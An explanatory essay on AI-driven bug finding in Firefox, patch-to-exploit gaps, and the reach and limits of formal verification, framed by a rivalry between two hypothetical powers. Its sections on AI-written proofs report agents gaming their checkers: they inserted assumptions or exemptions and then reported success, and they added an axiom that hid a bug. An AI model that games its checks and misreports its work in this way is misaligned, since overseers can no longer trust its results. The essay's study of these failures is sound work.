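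The 5.7 percent figure is weaker evidence about rivals than it looks. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article about how the US government decides whether to disclose flaws, points out that the collection was small and possibly unusual. It adds that the study measured how often flaws became public, not how often a hostile government finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which is more worrying. Ablon, the study's lead author, said that ideally the study would have compared several private collections.

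A low rate of rediscovery also doesn't show that flaws are dense, because it could mean that few people are looking for them. In the model, the chance that a defender finds any particular flaw is *n*/*N*, which is small in either case. In 2017 the search depended on scarce experts. AI has since made it much cheaper, so the old rates are weak evidence of how long a flaw would stay secret today.

### Firefox in 2026

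Firefox is a good test of how well AI can find software flaws, because experts and automated tools had already examined it for years. Its developers fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that they fixed 423 in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 of these, and the developers fixed them all in a single release, Firefox 150. Some of the flaws fixed around that time were 15 or 20 years old.

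The developers tell the model that a certain part of the code contains a bug, then ask it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. Running the test filters out most of the false alarms, which had made earlier AI bug reports nearly useless. *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group, describes a similar change across open-source projects. Most AI reports they received in 2025 were junk, while those from 2026 are usually worth reading, though they often misjudge how serious a flaw is.

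Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. It did not build exploits to see which ones an attacker could use. Firefox runs each website's code inside a restricted process called a sandbox, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a computer.

The logs also showed the AI repeatedly trying and failing to escape the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. Researchers had escaped this way before, so Mozilla had locked the prototypes in the browser's most privileged process instead of fixing each case separately, and that change blocked the AI's attempts. This is some of the best evidence that a defender can remove a whole class of attack without finding every flaw, and Mozilla did it without a formal proof.

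Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April, argued that AI favors defenders. Attackers used to benefit from flaws that a human expert could find in months but no automated tool could find. They lose this advantage if machines can find every flaw that people can. According to Mozilla, software like Firefox has a finite number of defects, defenders can now find them all, and future models are unlikely to discover kinds of flaw that people can't understand. Mozilla made an exception for code that AI writes, which may become too complicated for people to follow. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favors defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

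One sweep did not find all the flaws in Firefox. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model had found 81 more by November. Some may have been in code written since April, but others may be flaws that the earlier model missed. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found them all.

Counting fixes won't settle whether the supply of flaws is running low. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that the number of published flaws is an unreliable measure of security, partly because companies don't have to publish flaws they find themselves. Mozilla has also started listing separately certain flaws it used to group together, which raises the count without making Firefox less secure. Better evidence would be fewer flaws turning up each time the same code is searched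 again with equal or greater effort.

The Firefox team now spends 27 percent of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10 percent a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). A defender that finds flaws faster than it can fix them gains little from finding more, and its list of unfixed flaws would be very valuable to an attacker who stole it.

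### The time between a fix and an update

Even a finished fix can help attackers. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a fix before Mozilla sends it to users as an update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) reports an experiment with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. Working from published fixes, the model built attacks on six recent Firefox releases before the updates reached users, using about $1,000 of computing. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read the victim's files and steal saved passwords.

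For these releases, an attacker needed less time after a fix became public than Mozilla needed to deliver it. The experiment shows that an attacker could do this, but it didn't measure how often real attackers do. Firefox moved to a faster release schedule in September 2026, and the gap will narrow further if Mozilla can keep fixes private until the update is ready.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a handful of organizations under Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. This let defenders search with it while most attackers could not, so in the model above, *n* was large for defenders and small for attackers. A and B would have a similar arrangement only if someone they both trusted gave each of them first access to tools for searching its own software.

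*AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that AI was strengthening both attack and defense, but did not conclude which gains more. It also found that there were no widely accepted criteria for measuring how good generative AI is at either. AI agents can already carry out several stages of an intrusion with little human help. In one of GAO's examples, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. Better management would have stopped this attack, but perfect code would not have, since the attacker didn't use any newly discovered flaw.

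### When both sides are equally capable AI systems

Contests between human attackers and defenders are a poor guide to one between A and B, because some of the attackers' advantages come from how human organizations work. Mozilla has to deliver updates to some 200 million people, many of whom put off installing them. B controls its own machines and might update all of them within minutes of finding a flaw, without showing A the fix. It would also lose track of fewer old servers. If Slayton is right that most failures of defense result from poor management, a well-run AI system could remove much of the attacker's present advantage. It would still need to test its fixes, since one bad update installed everywhere at once could do as much damage as an attack.

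AI would also reduce some obstacles to attack. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, observes that cyberattacks played a fairly small role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and attributes this partly to the months of planning and thousands of hours of labor that sophisticated attacks require. An AI system that could run a whole attack by itself would need much less time, so B would be less likely to notice the preparations, and a flaw that stayed open for a day would be more useful to A.

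Withers also worries about the price of running the best models. Suppose B's software has 1,000 parts and a thorough search costs $1 million per part, or $1 billion in total. If B can afford to search only 900 parts, A can pick parts at random and expect to spend about $10 million to reach one that B skipped. That part may have no flaws, but A can keep trying. A's advantage in this example comes entirely from the parts B skipped. If B searches all 1,000, A has to search better than B did, because spending the same amount on a part may find nothing new. Falling prices therefore help B most if they let it search every part.

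Two rivals that are equally capable on average can still be unequal at a given moment. If A finishes training a better model a month before B does, it can spend that month searching for flaws that B's older model can't find. The 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox suggest how much of an advantage such a lead might give, although nobody knows how many of them Mythos would have found with more time. A also has some control over the overlap that protects B when both sides use similar tools, because A can try to make its search different from B's, for instance by using several unrelated models.

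B could try to estimate how many flaws it has left. Suppose it runs two independent searches. The first finds 80 flaws, and the second finds 90, including 72 of the first 80. The second search found 90 percent of the flaws the first did, so it presumably found about 90 percent of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 100. Together the searches found 98, leaving about two. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

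This would give B evidence about its security without any proof. But the estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for both searches to find, and those are the flaws an attacker would most want. The method also assumes that flaws are separate defects B can fix one at a time, which may not be true of neural networks. Even where the method works, it estimates that about two flaws remain, and a further search that finds nothing would not show that they are gone.

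## What a formal proof says about a program's security

A formal proof can show that a program has no flaws of one particular kind, which searching for them can't do. For decades, these proofs took so much expert labor that almost nobody wrote them, but AI has recently greatly reduced that labor.

### A small proof

Suppose one of B's programs holds a table with ten slots, numbered 0 to 9. It receives a number *i* from outside and returns the contents of slots *i* and *i* + 1. Reading past the end of the table would return whatever came next in memory, perhaps part of a password, so the programmer adds a check. If *i* + 1 is at most 9, the program reads the two slots. Otherwise it returns an error.

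To verify this program formally, B's engineers start with a model of the machine. In the model, *i* is a 32-bit number from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and addition wraps around, so adding 1 to the largest value gives 0. They then write the specification, which is that every slot the program reads has a number from 0 to 9. The proof is a series of steps from the model to the specification, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. A small program called a checker goes through the steps and rejects the proof if any of them breaks a rule.

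The proof of this program fails. The program reads the slots only when *i* + 1 is at most 9, which in ordinary arithmetic would mean *i* is at most 8. But if *i* is 4,294,967,295, then *i* + 1 wraps around to 0, so the check passes and the program tries to read slot 4,294,967,295.

Changing the check to "*i* is at most 8" fixes the flaw, and the proof now has two cases:

- If *i* is at most 8, then *i* + 1 lies between 1 and 9 without wrapping around, so both reads stay inside the table.
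- If *i* is more than 8, the program reads nothing.

Every value of *i* falls into one of these cases, so two short arguments cover all 4.3 billion inputs. A tester who tried 0, 5, 8, 9 and 1,000 would have seen correct behavior from both versions. A million random inputs would have had only about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including the bad one.

The result depends on how the proof models the machine's numbers. If the engineers had treated *i* as a whole number with no upper limit, they could have proved the faulty version safe. The checker would have correctly accepted the proof, because the program is safe on a machine with unlimited numbers, but B's machine limits how large a number can be.

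Most real programs also contain loops. To prove something about a loop, engineers find a statement that is true before the first pass and show that each pass keeps it true. The Linux flaw CVE-2024-53104 involved two loops. The first counted the entries in a description sent by a USB camera, to decide how much memory to set aside, and the second wrote the entries into that memory. When the count was too low, the second loop wrote past the end of the memory. Runtime Verification, a company that specializes in such proofs, proved that in its own version of the code the count is never lower than the number of entries written. It had not yet finished the proof for the whole routine.

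### Trusting a proof that nobody reads

In the 1970s, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs about programs would never earn much trust. They said that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another and reuse it, and that nobody would do this for thousands of dull lines of proof about a program. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits the subject at a time of new interest in formal verification among engineers, which Gavran attributes mainly to AI coding.

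A proof checker removes much of the need for people to read the proof. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote mathematical proofs that no person reviewed. The kernel of the proof assistant Lean, a compact program, checked every step. Trusting the result therefore required trusting the kernel and the statement it had checked, but not the AI. B could accept a proof on the same basis from an AI system it distrusts, or even from A.

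A bug in the checker could still let a false proof through. One precaution is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people. Lean (2026), a presentation about the proof assistant, points out that disagreements between such checkers reveal bugs that no single checker would catch alone.

People still have to read the statement and decide whether it is what they wanted to know. Since formal statements can be as hard to read as code, Hickey's agents also had to write a simpler restatement and prove that the original implies it. The restatement may leave something out, but everything in it follows from what the agents proved.

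### Safe memory, right answers and secrets

The table example is about memory safety, which means a program never reads or writes memory outside the areas set aside for its use. An attacker who can write outside those areas can often make the program run any instructions they choose. The specification for memory safety is much the same for every program, so nobody has to spell out what a particular program is for.

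A program can be memory-safe and still give wrong answers. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, describes a function meant to add 1 to every number in a list and return the average. A faulty version adds 1 to the total instead. Given the list 0, 0, it returns one half instead of 1, although it never touches forbidden memory. Functional correctness means that the program gives the right output for every permitted input. To prove it for this function, Lahiri first shows that adding 1 to each of *n* numbers raises their sum by *n*. Dividing by *n* then raises the average by exactly 1, as long as the list isn't empty. Someone also has to specify the right answer, which is easy for an average and much harder for an email program.

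Information-flow security concerns what outsiders can learn. Suppose a program receives a public input *x* and holds a secret *s*. It leaks nothing if, for every *x* and any two secrets *s* and *s*′,

out(*x*, *s*) = out(*x*, *s*′),

where "out" is everything an outsider can observe. The condition compares two runs, so watching a single run can never show whether it holds. In practice, engineers make exceptions for what the program is meant to reveal, such as whether a password was correct.

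An outsider may be able to observe how long a program takes to run. A password check that compares letters one by one and stops at the first mismatch always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer when more letters match before the mismatch. If the password has eight lowercase letters, an attacker who can measure the difference needs at most 208 guesses, instead of up to about 209 billion. A proof that ignores timing would not reveal this problem.

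B therefore has to know which property it has proved. A memory-safe program will still give A the keys to B's power stations if its rules wrongly allow A to have them.

### A kernel, a compiler and a helicopter

Hickey names seL4 and CompCert, which expert teams built over years, among the landmarks of software proof. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. A flaw in a kernel can undo the security of everything that runs on it. In 2009, Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code match their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about 2. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof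 work found another 144.

In their proof of seL4, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code all worked correctly. Later proofs covered the machine code on one type of processor, so they no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct. Researchers also proved that seL4 can stop information from flowing between programs that should be separate, but this proof does not cover information leaked through differences in timing.

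A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a processor runs, and a mistake in translation can break a program whose source code is correct. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. According to the security firm zkSecurity, engineers prove the C code correct, and CompCert's proof extends that result to the machine code.

In 2011, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr reported testing CompCert and other compilers with a tool they had built to write random C programs. The tool exposed more than 325 bugs in various compilers. The few they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover or in CompCert's description of the target processor. After about six years of processor time, they had found no program that the latest development version of CompCert translated wrongly. It was the only compiler they tested with that result.

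A more recent test of a different program had a similar result. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes 105 million trial runs of a proven version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The runs exposed no memory flaws in the proven code but found one in the Lean runtime, the unproven software underneath it.

These tests looked for accidental bugs, while the US military research agency DARPA paid people to try to break in. Its HACMS program, which began in 2012, put seL4 and other high-assurance software on an uncrewed Boeing helicopter called Little Bird. A professional attack team then had six weeks and more access than a real enemy could expect, including control of one part of the helicopter's computer system. It could not reach the flight controls from there or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

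The engineers relied on a proven kernel to keep the unproven parts of the helicopter's software away from the critical ones, so the attackers could take over one part without gaining the rest. This is encouraging for B, because a decisive exploit has to get through this sort of barrier. But six weeks of work by a human team is weak evidence about what an AI system could do with a year, and a failed attack cannot show that no attack would succeed. The proof is better evidence of that, for the properties it covers.

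### 123 libraries in 2026

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the proofs.

All of the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watches for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to the library. The proofs cover 239 of these entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

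The project turned each test automatically into a specification. The fuzzing test asks whether the program crashes on the inputs tried so far, and the specification requires it to exit normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. (An assertion is a condition the programmer wrote into the code because it should always hold.)

Claude proved these statements about the compiled programs, which are instructions for RISC-V, a type of processor with a relatively simple and openly published design. Because the proof is about the compiler's output, bugs in the compiler don't affect the result, and the libraries' developers don't have to rewrite anything in a special language.

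The proofs total about 180 million lines, roughly 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Nobody will read them, as critics in the 1970s feared, but the checker for Rocq, the proof assistant that Claude used, can check every line.

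If a library had a bug, the statement to be proved was false, so no proof could exist. Looking for proofs therefore exposed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, and Claude also prepared fixes for them. One bug in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, let certain inputs overflow a buffer, so the program wrote past the end of the memory set aside for them. Other bugs were mistakes in logic.

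Two smaller parts of the project proved more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved the functional correctness of the zlib code in the Linux kernel, meaning that the code follows the published standard for that compression format. It also wrote an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for part of the Python language, and proved that it matches a formal description of how standard Python behaves. To check that description, the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and standard Python. The results agreed 99.95 percent of the time, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all in unusual cases already known to differ.

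The 239 main proofs cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, and leave out code that a program loads from elsewhere as it starts. They also assume that the processor and the Linux system calls behave as modeled. They address only crashes and failed assertions, so a library could pass and still return wrong results or leak a secret. A proof about one entry point covers only the code that the entry point can reach.

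Suppose B uses the proven version of one of these libraries to read files that A sends. A can no longer take over the program with a malformed file, which is a common way to break into a computer. The proof would not cover a 65 MB file, but B could reject anything that large. Guarantees like this are narrow, but B can arrange its system so that they apply.

Most servers and personal computers use x86 processors, whose instructions are considerably harder to model than RISC-V's. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers everything one Linux program does on an x86 processor, including the standard C library built into the program. Zellic and V12, the two companies behind the work, believe the proof is the first of its kind.

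### When AI writes the program and the proof

Anthropic and Theorem began with software that people already used, but AI can also write new software together with its proof. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents wrote encryption routines and several programs for secure communication, about 78,000 lines in all, in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. A tool called GNATprove breaks the claim that a SPARK program is correct into many small statements and tries to prove each one. When it can't prove one, it returns an error message, often with an input that makes the statement false, and the agent tries again. Philipp gave the agents general direction but wrote no code or proofs for them.

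GNATprove proved all 49,280 of these statements. Together they establish functional correctness, meaning that the code computes what its specification says it should, for some of the simpler routines, such as the AES cipher. For all of the communication programs, and for the ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers, they show only that certain runtime errors, such as reading outside an array, can't happen.

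Real defects survived the proofs. In one case, the agent was writing a version of SSH, a standard way to log in securely to a remote computer. The two computers create a shared key by combining four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. GNATprove proved every statement, and the opening exchange with OpenSSH, an independent version of the program, appeared to work. But the first encrypted message failed because the two programs had different keys. The specification didn't include the correct order, so GNATprove didn't check it.

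In another case, the agent wrote an encryption routine that packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the cipher. The proofs again succeeded, but standard test values for the larger versions revealed the mistake.

Both defects caused visible failures when Philipp compared the software with something independent. A mistake that weakened security while everything kept working would have been harder to notice, and that kind of mistake matters most between A and B.

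The agents also cheated. When one of them couldn't prove some statements, it inserted a command that made GNATprove assume them, then reported success. Philipp caught this and banned the practice. The agent later got a similar result by marking large parts of the code as exempt from proof. Some code, such as the part that handles network connections, needs exemptions, so they can't be banned automatically and a person has to review each one.

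Lahiri's experiments used 103 correct Python programs and 103 with known bugs. The AI had to translate each program into a language built for proof before it could prove anything. An unrestricted agent "proved" 98 percent of the programs in each group correct. The checker worked properly, but a valid proof about a translation doesn't show that the original program is correct if the two don't match.

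Lahiri improved on this by splitting the work into stages and hiding the goal from the AI while it translated. The AI also had to prove any claim that a program was faulty, and could withhold a verdict when it had no proof. This version gave a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and about 92 percent of those verdicts were correct. Most of its mistakes came from wrong assumptions about which inputs a program had to handle.

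Anthropic's approach leaves less room for this kind of error. It uses the compiled program itself instead of a separate description, applies the same processor model to every library, and takes the properties to be proved from existing tests. An agent can still fail to find a proof, but it has fewer opportunities to prove something easier. However, existing tests mostly check for crashes. To prove that B's login system admits only the right people, someone would have to write a new specification, and B would have to trust it.

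### What proofs cost now

Until recently, even an AI that was good at proofs needed an expert to guide it. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer found that Claude could complete many difficult steps alone but still needed a "project manager". Philipp, by contrast, produced several of the later modules in a single, largely unattended run.

The savings are large but hard to measure precisely. Philipp supervised the AI for about 6 hours on one cipher, while a junior developer had taken about six weeks on a comparable program and proof. Allowing for time spent reviewing the work and preparing the agent's instructions, Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than doing the work by hand, but calls this single comparison illustrative only. Three of the modules together cost about 150 euros in AI fees. The Lean presentation reports a smaller saving on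 a harder job. Verifying the part of the programming language Move that checks how programs share data took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it.

Small teams can also attempt more. In five weeks, Hickey and a group of AI agents produced a compiler with proofs about its translation, a simple system for running several tasks at once, and the design of a working processor. In the version Hickey measured, only about 32 percent of the chip's memory cells came from designs that Lean had checked, and AI agents had written the rest in the usual way. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods, so the result doesn't show that any engineer could do the same.

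Formal proofs are now feasible for much of the code that handles files and messages from strangers, and for encryption routines and small kernels. Whole applications are also becoming targets for verification. Gavran mentions Signal Shot, an effort to verify the Signal messaging app from end to end. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs take less effort, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that people mean very different things when they call a system "formally verified".

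Proofs that take little labor can also be redone for each of B's weekly updates. When a kernel proof took 20 person-years, B would have had to choose between proven software and current software. If an AI system can repair a proof in hours, B can require a new proof before each update goes live. An update that introduced a flaw of the kind the proof covers would then never reach the machines that A can attack.

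## How much of a whole system proofs can cover

If B runs only proven software, A has to attack something the proofs leave out. B's engineers may have proved the wrong property, a processor may do things its manual doesn't mention, or a technician may take a bribe. Proofs can protect B from every exploit only if they cover all of these.

A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes to be correct without proving. For the small proof about the ten-slot table, this includes the specification, the model of the machine, the proof checker and the chip. A flaw in any of them could let A in even if the proof is valid. The table divides B's system into eight layers.

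| Layer | What engineers can prove now | What they could prove in principle | What they can only measure or guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | That it implies simpler statements people can read | That the specifications of all B's programs fit together | Whether it expresses what B needs |
| Model of the program | That the model matches the real code, for small and medium-sized programs | The same for all of B's conventional software | Whether the machine runs the code that has the proof |
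| Proof checker and runtime | That a small checker follows its rules | The same for the whole runtime | Whether independent checkers agree |
| Compiler | That its output is correct, or that the compiled program itself is | The same for very large programs | Very little |
| Processor | That a simple chip design follows its instruction set | That the design leaks no secrets through timing | Whether the finished chip matches the design |
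| Physical machine | Facts about simplified models of circuits | Limits on failure rates, given a physical model | Tampering, heat, radiation and stray signals |
| Supply chain | That B's update system rejects unapproved software | The same for every device B owns | Whether a factory has altered a chip |
| Operators | That no single person can authorize a given action | The same for every critical action | Whether enough people will resist bribes, threats and persuasion |

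### Proving the wrong thing

In 2017, Wi-Fi security failed even though its two main parts had correct security proofs. Under the WPA2 standard, a device and an access point exchange four messages to set up a key. They then encrypt each packet using the key and a packet number, which goes up by one each time. Researchers had proved in 2005 that the four-message exchange produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as no packet number is used twice with the same key.

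Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a way to make the numbers repeat. The attacker blocks the device's reply to the third message, so the access point sends that message again. The device then installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter to zero. The encryption combines each message *m* with a string of bits *k* that depends only on the key and the packet number. It does this with the operation ⊕, which flips a bit of *m* wherever *k* has a 1. If two messages share the same *k*, an eavesdropper can combine the encrypted versions and cancel it out:

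(*m*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*m*<sub>2</sub> ⊕ *k*) = *m*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *m*<sub>2</sub>.

Anyone who can guess the first message can now work out the second. According to *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), researchers had examined each part closely, but apparently nobody had examined the two together. Researchers later modeled the parts together and proved that the patched protocol resists a large class of such attacks, which took about 12 person-months. Proof could therefore close this gap once somebody knew to look there.

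Specifications can also contain ordinary mistakes. Symbolic Software (2026) reports finding a wrong rounding constant in the specification of libcrux, a verified cryptographic library. Code that matched that part of the specification would compute the wrong result. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with the company behind libcrux. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mentions ten more specification errors that researchers found in real-world libraries, including an Amazon encryption library.

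A theorem can also be true but useless. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. One theorem was supposed to show that files stay consistent after a power failure. The agents had proved it assuming that the computer starts each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it didn't cover the disk as the power failure had left it. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read all of it and found out only when they asked whether the work was finished. The final version covers files that survive a restart.

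AI systems often make such mistakes when they write specifications. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, an AI had to formalize the deliberately false claim that if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51. The correct value is 5 × 9 = 45. The AI's version required *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. They also cite an agent that got 89.5 percent of its formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile, meaning the proof software accepted them as well-formed. Only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. Using a second AI as a judge helps only partly, since AI judges in another study they cite missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

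This problem is easier when people already agree on the right statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of AI agents produced a machine-checked proof of the theorem in just under two weeks. A separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the statement in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. B has no such reference for most of its software. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it easy to write down the requirement that nobody gets in without valid credentials, but even that requirement lets A in if it tricks a technician into issuing valid credentials.

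### Where proven code meets everything else

Lahiri's AI could "prove" faulty programs correct by mistranslating them, and AI-written models of larger systems can be just as unfaithful. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to write a formal description of Etcd, a system that keeps copies of data on several servers. Etcd uses a published method called Raft, and Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. Its answer passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's code. An AI-written model of another system, ZooKeeper, kept outdated votes that the real program overwrites. Across the leading AI models, such descriptions scored almost 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for conformance to the real code.

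A second proof can connect the model to the code. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how Category's engineers wrote a proof about a model of a blockchain's balance checks, then proved that the actual C++ function is equivalent to the model. Anthropic and Theorem avoided the need for this second proof by writing their library proofs directly about the compiled programs.

Even when proven code is correct, bugs can occur where it exchanges data with other software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers. The researchers found 16 bugs, but none in the proven protocols, even though they searched for more than eight months and looked for protocol bugs in particular. Eleven bugs were in the thin layer of unproven code that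 connects the protocols to the network and disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools.

The proof for Chapar, one of the systems, assumed that the network would deliver every message exactly once. But the connecting code used a type of network message that can get lost or arrive twice, so users could see outdated data. In Verdi, another system, a user could put a line break and a second command inside the name of a record. The server carried out both commands and then gave wrong answers to later requests. A could use a flaw like this without finding any mistake in the proof.

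These connecting layers were usually only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for them that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. B could test its own connecting layers in the same way, or extend the proof to include them. The xv6 proof does the latter on a small scale, covering the start-up code, the kernel, a disk controller and several simple programs together. If someone types "echo hello world", the theorem guarantees that the computer will print "hello world", one of a few listed error messages, or nothing. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, for a kernel of 8,725 machine instructions.

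### Checkers, runtimes and compilers

The flaw reported on kirancodes.me in April 2026 beneath a proven compression library was the same kind of mistake as the one in the ten-slot table. To store *n* bytes, the Lean runtime allocated 24 + *n* bytes, and on a 64-bit machine this sum wraps around after 2<sup>64</sup> − 1. A 156-byte file could falsely list its data size as 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes. The runtime then allocated only 23 bytes and could write past the end of them. The flaw was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time, so it also lay beneath many other programs, however good their own proofs were.

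Two of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found could make a verification tool accept incorrect programs. Such bugs are more dangerous if an AI writes the proofs, because it may find one and use it to get a false proof accepted. Agents can also add axioms, which are statements that the checker accepts without proof. When one of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents couldn't complete a proof, it altered the kernel and added a new axiom, which hid a real bug that the agent had not noticed. Their project automatically lists every axiom the main theorem depends on, so people can spot such additions.

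Proof checkers can be small enough for people to inspect. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one for the Metamath language that is about 300 lines of Python. B could also build a separate runtime for its critical programs, or write those programs to run without one.

Compiler errors can also create vulnerabilities. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, one error in an old version of the Linux kernel might have let attackers gain extra privileges. Proofs about compiled programs avoid this risk, but they used to be impractical because somebody had to repair them whenever the source code changed. Even a small change can alter instructions and addresses throughout the compiled program. After each change to xv6, an AI agent made these repairs within several hours.

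### Chips that do more than the manual describes

A proof about machine code relies on a model of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a mistake in the official formal model of RISC-V when part of their proof failed. In the model, one processor core could accidentally restore a memory mapping that another core had just deleted.

Luckily, the mistake made the modeled hardware behave worse than the real chip. If a model leaves out something harmful that the real chip can do, the proof may succeed without any warning. To look for such omissions, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short test programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, and checked that the model allowed every result. This is good evidence for the model, but only for the behavior that the tests brought out.

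Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploited an omission of this kind. To save time, processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. If the guess is wrong, they discard the results, but traces of the discarded work remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. Suppose the discarded instructions read a secret number between 0 and 255, then use it to pick which entry to read from a 256-entry table. That entry is now in the cache, so it is faster to read than the others. An attacker who times a read of each entry learns the secret.

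The processor's final results were all correct, so a model that described only those results would not have revealed the leak. Engineers can include timing in the model and prove that the timing doesn't depend on secrets, but they need to know the chip's internal design. The xv6 proof doesn't cover leaks between programs. B can protect itself more simply by never running A's code on the same machine as anything secret.

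Physical effects are harder to model completely. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could flip bits in a memory chip just by repeatedly reading neighboring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. Almost every proof about software assumes that memory keeps what the program stores in it.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof to hardware. They propose sensors for temperature, radiation, acceleration and electric fields, and a proof that these would detect every physically possible attack. A device that detected tampering would erase its cryptographic keys or disable itself. They concede that an attacker with enough energy can destroy any device, and that self-destruction gives attackers a way to shut devices down. If A could trigger the tamper sensors on all of B's weapons at once, it might have a decisive exploit without controlling any of them.

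### Factories and people

In 2024 an engineer found a back door in XZ, a compression library that many Linux systems use, after noticing that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. A contributor had spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust before adding it. Part of the back door was in the released package but not in the public source code, so a proof about the public code would have missed it. B can avoid this problem, for any property in its specification, by proving properties of compiled programs and installing only those exact files.

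B has no equally good check for chips. Examining every layer of a chip usually destroys it, so B can test only a sample. If a factory has altered 1 percent of its chips and B takes apart 100 at random, B has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the factory has altered one in 10,000, the chance is about 1 percent. A may need only one altered chip in the right machine. B can reduce the danger by buying from several suppliers and having their chips check one another's results, so that A would have to corrupt several factories.

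B may be easiest to attack through its human operators, if it has any. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. People also undermine security without an adversary's help. Tegmark and Omohundro note that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000". A proof that the missiles would launch only with the right code would have been correct, but it would have provided almost no protection because the code was so easy to guess.

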